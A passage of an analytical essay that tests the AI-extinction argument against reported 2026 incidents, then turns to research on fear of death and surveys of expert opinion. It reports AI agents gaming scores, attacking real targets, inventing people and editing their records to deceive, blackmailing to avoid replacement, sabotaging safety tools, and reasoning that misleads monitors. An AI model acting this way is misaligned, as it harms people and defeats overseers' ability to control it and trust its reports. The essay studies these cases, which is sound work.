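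This fits the premise that an AI's wants will only loosely match what its developers intended, since OpenAI wanted agents that solved problems and got agents that looked for a way to score without solving them. It also fits the premise about resources and obstacles, because the agents used allies and other people's computers to pursue a high score. Cotra found that some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something, often after others had pressed them to. An agent that valued its own success above everything wouldn't do that, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI meant to reward this behavior. The agents may have been imitating human teamwork, which is common in the text they learned from.

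Cotra thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier. Most warnings about AI give no date, but she expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, attributed the same attack to a failure of containment that ordinary security practice could have prevented. His explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because stronger containment would have stopped the agents, but their training made them try to get past it. Moody objects to the word "rogue", which he thinks makes software sound human and hides more important issues, though he admits that it is hard to describe the agents' sacrifices in other terms.

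In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real targets during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the tests gave them access. Anthropic said at the time that the models had apparently believed everything was part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that account, at least as a full explanation, after re-running one model, Mythos 5, from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Strong hints that the targets were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the model recognised the same outputs as real much more often when they saw them without the preceding context.

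Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. It couldn't find a single cause, and its pre-release tests hadn't warned of anything so severe. Both are what the premise about growing AI would lead one to expect. Mythos 5 had also shown instrumental convergence on a very small scale when it looked for money to pay for something it needed along the way, though nobody had given it the goal of getting money.

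The company also offers a rival explanation, that the models did what people had asked with too little regard for who got hurt. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, tried to evade oversight or worked with other agents, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as bad. This counts against the idea that the models had strange wants of their own. A superintelligence that pursued its assigned task recklessly could also kill people, though recklessness may be easier to train away than a hidden goal.

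A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to explain that way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst, as Moody reports, an agent invented several people to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look innocent. This resembles the deception that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from a system with people in its way. But the Institute had deliberately switched on internet access and hadn't told the models not to use it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that researchers didn't yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

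In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the summer's attacks. These cases bear on the premise about obstacles, and they are useful because they are ordinary, whereas an agent that goes around restrictions only in hacking exercises may have learned to do so from the exercises.

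### Stories about evil machines

Critics and defenders have argued about experiments in which Claude blackmailed a fictional person to avoid being replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares would explain the blackmail by instrumental convergence. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic thinks Claude picked up the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and anxious to survive. Anthropic says newer models no longer do it.

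This explanation partly supports Watkins, who saw the machine's will to survive as a human trait that Yudkowsky had given it. If Anthropic is right, people who write about AI did give a machine their fear of death, through its training data. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody at the company intended this, which fits his premise about grown systems. But the repair supports Barnett and colleagues, who expect engineers to find and fix faults in weak systems.

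Fixing one fault may leave others. Anthropic's alignment blog has since described models that altered records, hid a code change, or acted against a user's instructions to protect another model. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model trained on real programming tasks began to sabotage safety tools and cooperate with malicious actors, though nobody had trained it to do either. This is good evidence for the premise about loosely matching wants, and it came from an experiment rather than an accident.

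### How much a bad year proves

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged there to be a very low but not quite negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It assessed the models of that summer. A year later, Anthropic reported behaviour more severe than any it had described before.

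How far this should move a reader depends on what else would have produced it. Yudkowsky insisted in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected Evidence", that if seeing something would raise your confidence in a theory, failing to see it has to lower your confidence. Suppose a reader gives the premise about loosely matching wants a 50% chance at the start of 2026. She thinks serious incidents that year have a 90% chance if the premise is true. If it is false she still gives them a 60% chance, because companies are in a hurry and make mistakes with their equipment. After the incidents she should be at 60%:

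0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

After a quiet year, she should have lowered her estimate to 20%, so the events of 2026 could have counted against the premise. They supported it instead, but only modestly, because careless companies were likely to have accidents even if the premise was false.

Some people have moved further. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, reports raising that estimate from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. If events were the only reason, Robins must think them about six times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that isn't. That is a lot to infer from incidents that poor containment also helps to explain. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a change of feeling in someone who had found Yudkowsky's 2022 list of lethalities convincing without feeling that it was real, and who had been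 "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

As a young man, Yudkowsky wrongly expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. His early dates for the Singularity, 2021 and then 2025, have passed too. The nanotechnology forecast matters more here because it closely resembles the extinction claim. He reasoned that a technology nobody had built was possible, that someone would build it, and that it would kill everyone.

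Yudkowsky was presumably right that physics allowed at least some of what he feared, but wrong about how soon engineers could build it. If he is making the same mistake about superintelligence, it will arrive later than he expects, but that doesn't affect his conditional claim that it would kill everyone. He may also be making the mistake about what a superintelligence could build. As Kraus notes, Sable invents microscopic factories that copy themselves and rearrange atoms, which is much the same technology that failed to appear by 2010. Kraus doubts that a system only moderately cleverer than us would find this easy. The argument could work without the factories, but their return suggests that Yudkowsky dropped the date while still assuming that such technology is easy to develop.

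Yudkowsky now avoids giving any dates. In a LessWrong discussion, Randall quotes him as calling the naming of particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Avoiding them is a reasonable response to having been wrong, but it also makes him harder to prove wrong. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine guesses that in 2028 people will say AI is taking a little longer than they thought but is still imminent.

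Aaronson did not see as far ahead as Yudkowsky did, and he treats that as a reason to change his mind. But Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

The computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that successful forecasts show special insight. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) prefers critics who explain what is causing a problem, and argues that ignoring them can make a prediction self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky's career partly fits this pattern. He introduced DeepMind's founders to their first big investor, and later predicted that people would race to build dangerous AI. Nobody can check his record on conflicts between people and a stronger machine, because no such conflict has happened.

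### The parts nobody can test yet

Ronacher (2026) observes in *P(doom)* that people can switch off today's agents once they find them, and he doesn't think any agent is close to copying itself onto other computers to survive. He is less confident that the companies know what their systems are doing. The attacks of 2026 support this doubt. Anthropic did not discover a January attack until August, after missing it in an earlier search.

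Researchers can at least test particular defences. Kraus suggested having cheap models watch stronger ones for signs of malice. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the summer's incidents, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Such tests show which defences fail against current models, but not whether any defence would hold against something much cleverer than its designers.

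In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) argues that people who compare a superintelligence to a chess engine forget how slow the physical world is. A chess program can be sure of its next move, but a machine civilisation needs to obtain and transport enormous amounts of material, and a worldwide attack needs preparations that people might notice. Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which everyone dies by 2030, and slow logistics are a strong objection to that date. They are a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who give no date and whose fictional AI, Sable, waits while people keep its power stations running. Researchers can begin to study now whether cleverness can make up for slow experiments and supply chains, by measuring how much AI speeds up laboratories and factories.

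The premise that we get one chance is the hardest to test. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what this drop implies for the real world, because in every harmful case the newer models had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The drop resembles the steady improvement that Barnett and colleagues expect, but as models get better at recognising tests, good results become weaker evidence of how they would behave outside them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most dangerous system to get the best results.

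## Whether fear of death explains who worries about AI

If Watkins's explanation holds for people in general, those who fear death more should, on average, think extinction by AI more likely. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how thoughts of death affect belief, and a few have recently added questions about AI.

### Terror management theory

Most of this research goes back to *The Denial of Death* (1973) by the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker (not Adam Becker, the critic of Silicon Valley). Ernest Becker argued that people can't bear to be fully aware that they will die, so they build cultures that let them feel part of something lasting. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned this idea into terror management theory.

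According to the theory, a religion, a nation or a political cause protects people from the fear of death by giving life meaning and promising permanence. *Investigating the Role of Normative Support in Atheists’ Perceptions of Meaning* explains that this permanence can be literal, like an immortal soul, or symbolic, like work that people remember. Self-esteem also helps, because it is the feeling of living up to the standards of one's worldview.

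If that is right, people should defend their worldview more strongly just after a reminder of death, a state psychologists call mortality salience. In the standard experiment, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups. One group writes about how the thought of their own death makes them feel, and about what will happen to them as they die and afterwards. The other group writes about something like dental pain or watching television. Everyone then does a task that measures how strongly they hold to their worldview. In a well-known study from 1994, Americans who had imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than those who had imagined watching television.

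Many similar results followed. When researchers pooled the published experiments in 2010, the average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. An effect that size means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had written about death would be the stronger defender about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the reminder did nothing.

There were reasons to doubt an effect of that size. Some samples were as small as 17 people, and Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology, points out that hardly any of the published effects were below zero. Results from small experiments vary so much that if the true effect were only 0.07, about four in ten experiments with 20 people in each group would come out negative by chance. The scarcity of negative results suggests that researchers left many disappointing experiments unpublished.

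### Many Labs 4

Many Labs 4, which Klein and colleagues published in 2022, repeated the 1994 study with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories. The effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. In the comparison of two random people, this effect corresponds to 52% instead of 71%.

The Center for Open Science explains that the project set out to test whether replications fail because the people running them are inexperienced, as psychologists often claim. Some laboratories followed a protocol that experts on the theory had advised on, while others designed their own. The effect did not appear in either group.

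Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that Klein's team had departed from its own published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. They found a significant effect when they left out the laboratories with fewer. The theory's supporters had also said that the effect might appear only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who identified strongly with America. Such limits are reasonable for a test of patriotism, but applying the strictest version everywhere leaves only 272 people.

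In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues addressed the dispute by analysing the data under each of the 45 rules they found for deciding whom to include. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. The choice of rule therefore matters, but a critic has to choose it carefully to defend the original finding.

The wider dispute continues. *Not so terrifying after all?* reports another set of failed replications, but at least one psychologist who has argued against the theory for decades still believes the effect is real because his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

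The reminders do make people think about death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either death or dental pain. Many of them then completed words with missing letters, such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task straight away. It remains unclear whether such thoughts change anyone's opinions.

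### What the theory would predict about AI

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't quite support Watkins's argument. The theory is that people who think about death cling to whatever worldview they already have. A devout Catholic should become more devout, and an engineer who believes in progress should become more enthusiastic about AI.

Extinction would also take away the usual comforts about death, since nobody would be left to remember you or read your books, so we would expect most people to resist the idea. Zhou (2026), in *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era*, starts from a similar hypothesis, that people with more existential anxiety about AI will rely more on defences such as denial and repression. People who warn about AI like this sort of explanation. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists six speakers who blame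 denial or self-censorship for delays to safety work, and one who attributes talk of extinction to male status anxiety.

The idea of extinction may affect members of the rationalist community differently, because accepting it also brings them friends they admire and important work. Terror management theory might then explain why they defend the idea so hard, but not why they came to believe it.

The experiments also test a reminder that lasts a few minutes, while Watkins describes a fear that lasted for decades. Many Labs 4 therefore doesn't refute him, but it leaves him with little support from the best-known research on how fear of death shapes belief.

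### Studies of death and AI

A more direct approach is to ask the same people about death and AI. For a master's thesis at a Turkish university, *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, Ermut (2024) asked 323 adults 22 questions about existential concerns, which include death, loneliness and meaninglessness, and 16 about anxiety over AI. The two scores had a correlation of 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Existential concern had almost no correlation (0.02) with people's general attitude to AI.

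This is probably the best evidence for the prediction, but it is weak. The anxiety scale measures worry about things like learning to use AI and losing jobs to it, not extinction. People who worry about most things will tend to score high on both questionnaires, whether or not fear of death makes them worry about AI.

There is some evidence of such a general tendency. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. People who scored higher on neuroticism and loneliness had a more negative view of AI's large-scale effects. The survey included statements like "I worry that AI will take over the world", which is closer to the extinction claim than anything in Ermut's scale, but it did not measure death anxiety.

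*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reported that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death related to AI. The researchers took a general questionnaire about existential anxiety and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement, including "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Someone who agreed with that statement may simply have been afraid of dying. Nearly half of the participants said they weren't aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT, so it is hard to believe that AI was what frightened them.

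A term can also make a study sound more relevant than it is. *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) measures "annihilation anxiety" about AI, but the term refers to worry about human identity and autonomy.

*Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024), an experiment with 196 people, did use a death reminder. Participants said how far they would trust an autonomous robot surgeon. Thinking about death made them more willing to let a machine-like robot operate on them, but made no further difference when the robot looked human. Surgery is a special case, since a person thinking about death has good reason to want a capable surgeon. Still, this is the only one of these studies that can show cause and effect.

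None of these studies measured both fear of death and belief that AI will cause extinction, so the prediction remains untested. A proper test would measure how much people fear their own death and how likely they think AI is to cause extinction. It would also need to cover nuclear war and asteroids, because a frightened person might expect every kind of disaster. It would have to follow people over time, because someone who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone may well come to fear death more.

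### Who expects extinction

Until someone runs that study, one can look at who holds the belief. The usual source for what AI researchers think is still the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which found a median estimate of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one of the survey's questions asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers than the rest.

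Those answers predate the AI agents of 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey ran again in 2024, but the new results were still unpublished in October 2025.

Estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard on the subject, attendees gave a median of about 50%. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in that field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Both groups were likely to give high numbers because they had chosen to spend an evening or a career on the subject.

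Researchers' answers also depend on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of written answers from researchers about their concerns. The person who read most of them found the concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded than the extinction narratives suggest". This is compatible with a median of 5%, because researchers who give extinction a small probability may still name other concerns when asked what worries them about AI.

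The public learned how worried some insiders were in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him up. Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from existing models low, according to a BBC report reproduced by The Overspill (2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A second current employee confirmed some of what Coxon had said, according to Fortune (2026).

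Paul Christiano's statement is more surprising, because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He wrote that most people could die, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team.

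### How independent they are

These people's agreement with Yudkowsky would add little evidence if they had all taken the idea from him. Hubinger is the least independent of them, because he worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. But he now studies real models, which gives him evidence that Yudkowsky didn't have in 2008, and his estimate is far below Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

Christiano has known Yudkowsky's arguments for years and has publicly disagreed with him about how suddenly AI would become dangerous. His change of mind is therefore stronger evidence than agreement from someone who accepted the whole case from the start.

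Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had much less to do with Yudkowsky's circle. They spent decades developing neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Both began to warn the public about extinction in 2023. Hinton said he had come to think that digital minds have an advantage over biological ones, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. Nothing in either man's career suggests that he took up AI in the hope of living for ever. Both had surely come across the idea of a hostile superintelligence before, since Nick Bostrom's bestselling *Superintelligence* had spread it in 2014. But they could judge it with a technical knowledge of neural networks that Yudkowsky lacks.

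LeCun has the same prize and much the same expertise, but he isn't worried. To explain the difference by fear of death, someone would have to show that LeCun fears death less, and nobody seems to have tried.

Researchers' opinions about AI risk correlate to some extent with how well they know the arguments. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked AI experts which statements about risk they agreed with and how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the result as two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and attributes the disagreement partly to how familiar people were with those ideas. Yudkowsky could say that people worry once they understand the problem, while a critic could say that they worry once they have read Yudkowsky and his circle.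 A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, and people who were already worried may have read more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a similar doubt about the AI Impacts survey. It links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. The organisers' sympathies are a reason to look closely at how the questions were worded, but they aren't evidence of what the 1,321 researchers think.

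A simple formula shows how much shared influences can matter. If n people make estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

independent equivalent = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 1,321 people had a correlation of only 0.2, their answers would be worth about as much as five independent opinions. The 0.2 is invented, but any correlation of that order would make the size of the survey almost irrelevant. This is true of reassuring answers as well as alarming ones, because researchers who work for the same few companies and read the same papers can share a mistaken optimism.

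Another reason the statements of September 2026 are hard to count as separate pieces of evidence is that they came within days of each other. Some people had probably held these views for a long time and felt able to say so once Coxon had. If so, the number of people warning in public rose much faster than the number who were worried.

### From the group to one man

If researchers with no visible preoccupation with death can come to fear extinction by AI, Yudkowsky could have come to fear it for other reasons too. A debunking argument therefore can't assume that only a preoccupation with death leads people to this fear. But Yudkowsky may still have reached it by thinking about death, even if Hinton reached it by thinking about neural networks.

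A good study of the general public wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose it found a correlation of 0.23 between fear of death and belief in extinction, the same as Ermut found for anxiety about AI. If fear and belief both followed a bell curve, someone who feared death more than 98% of people would typically think extinction more likely than about 68% of people do. People with that level of fear would still disagree about extinction almost as much as the general public does.

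Even if the study found no correlation, Watkins could still be right about Yudkowsky. Peanuts are harmless to most people, so a survey of a whole city might find no connection between eating them and falling ill, but they can kill a man with an allergy. A doctor would have to test him to find out whether he had it.
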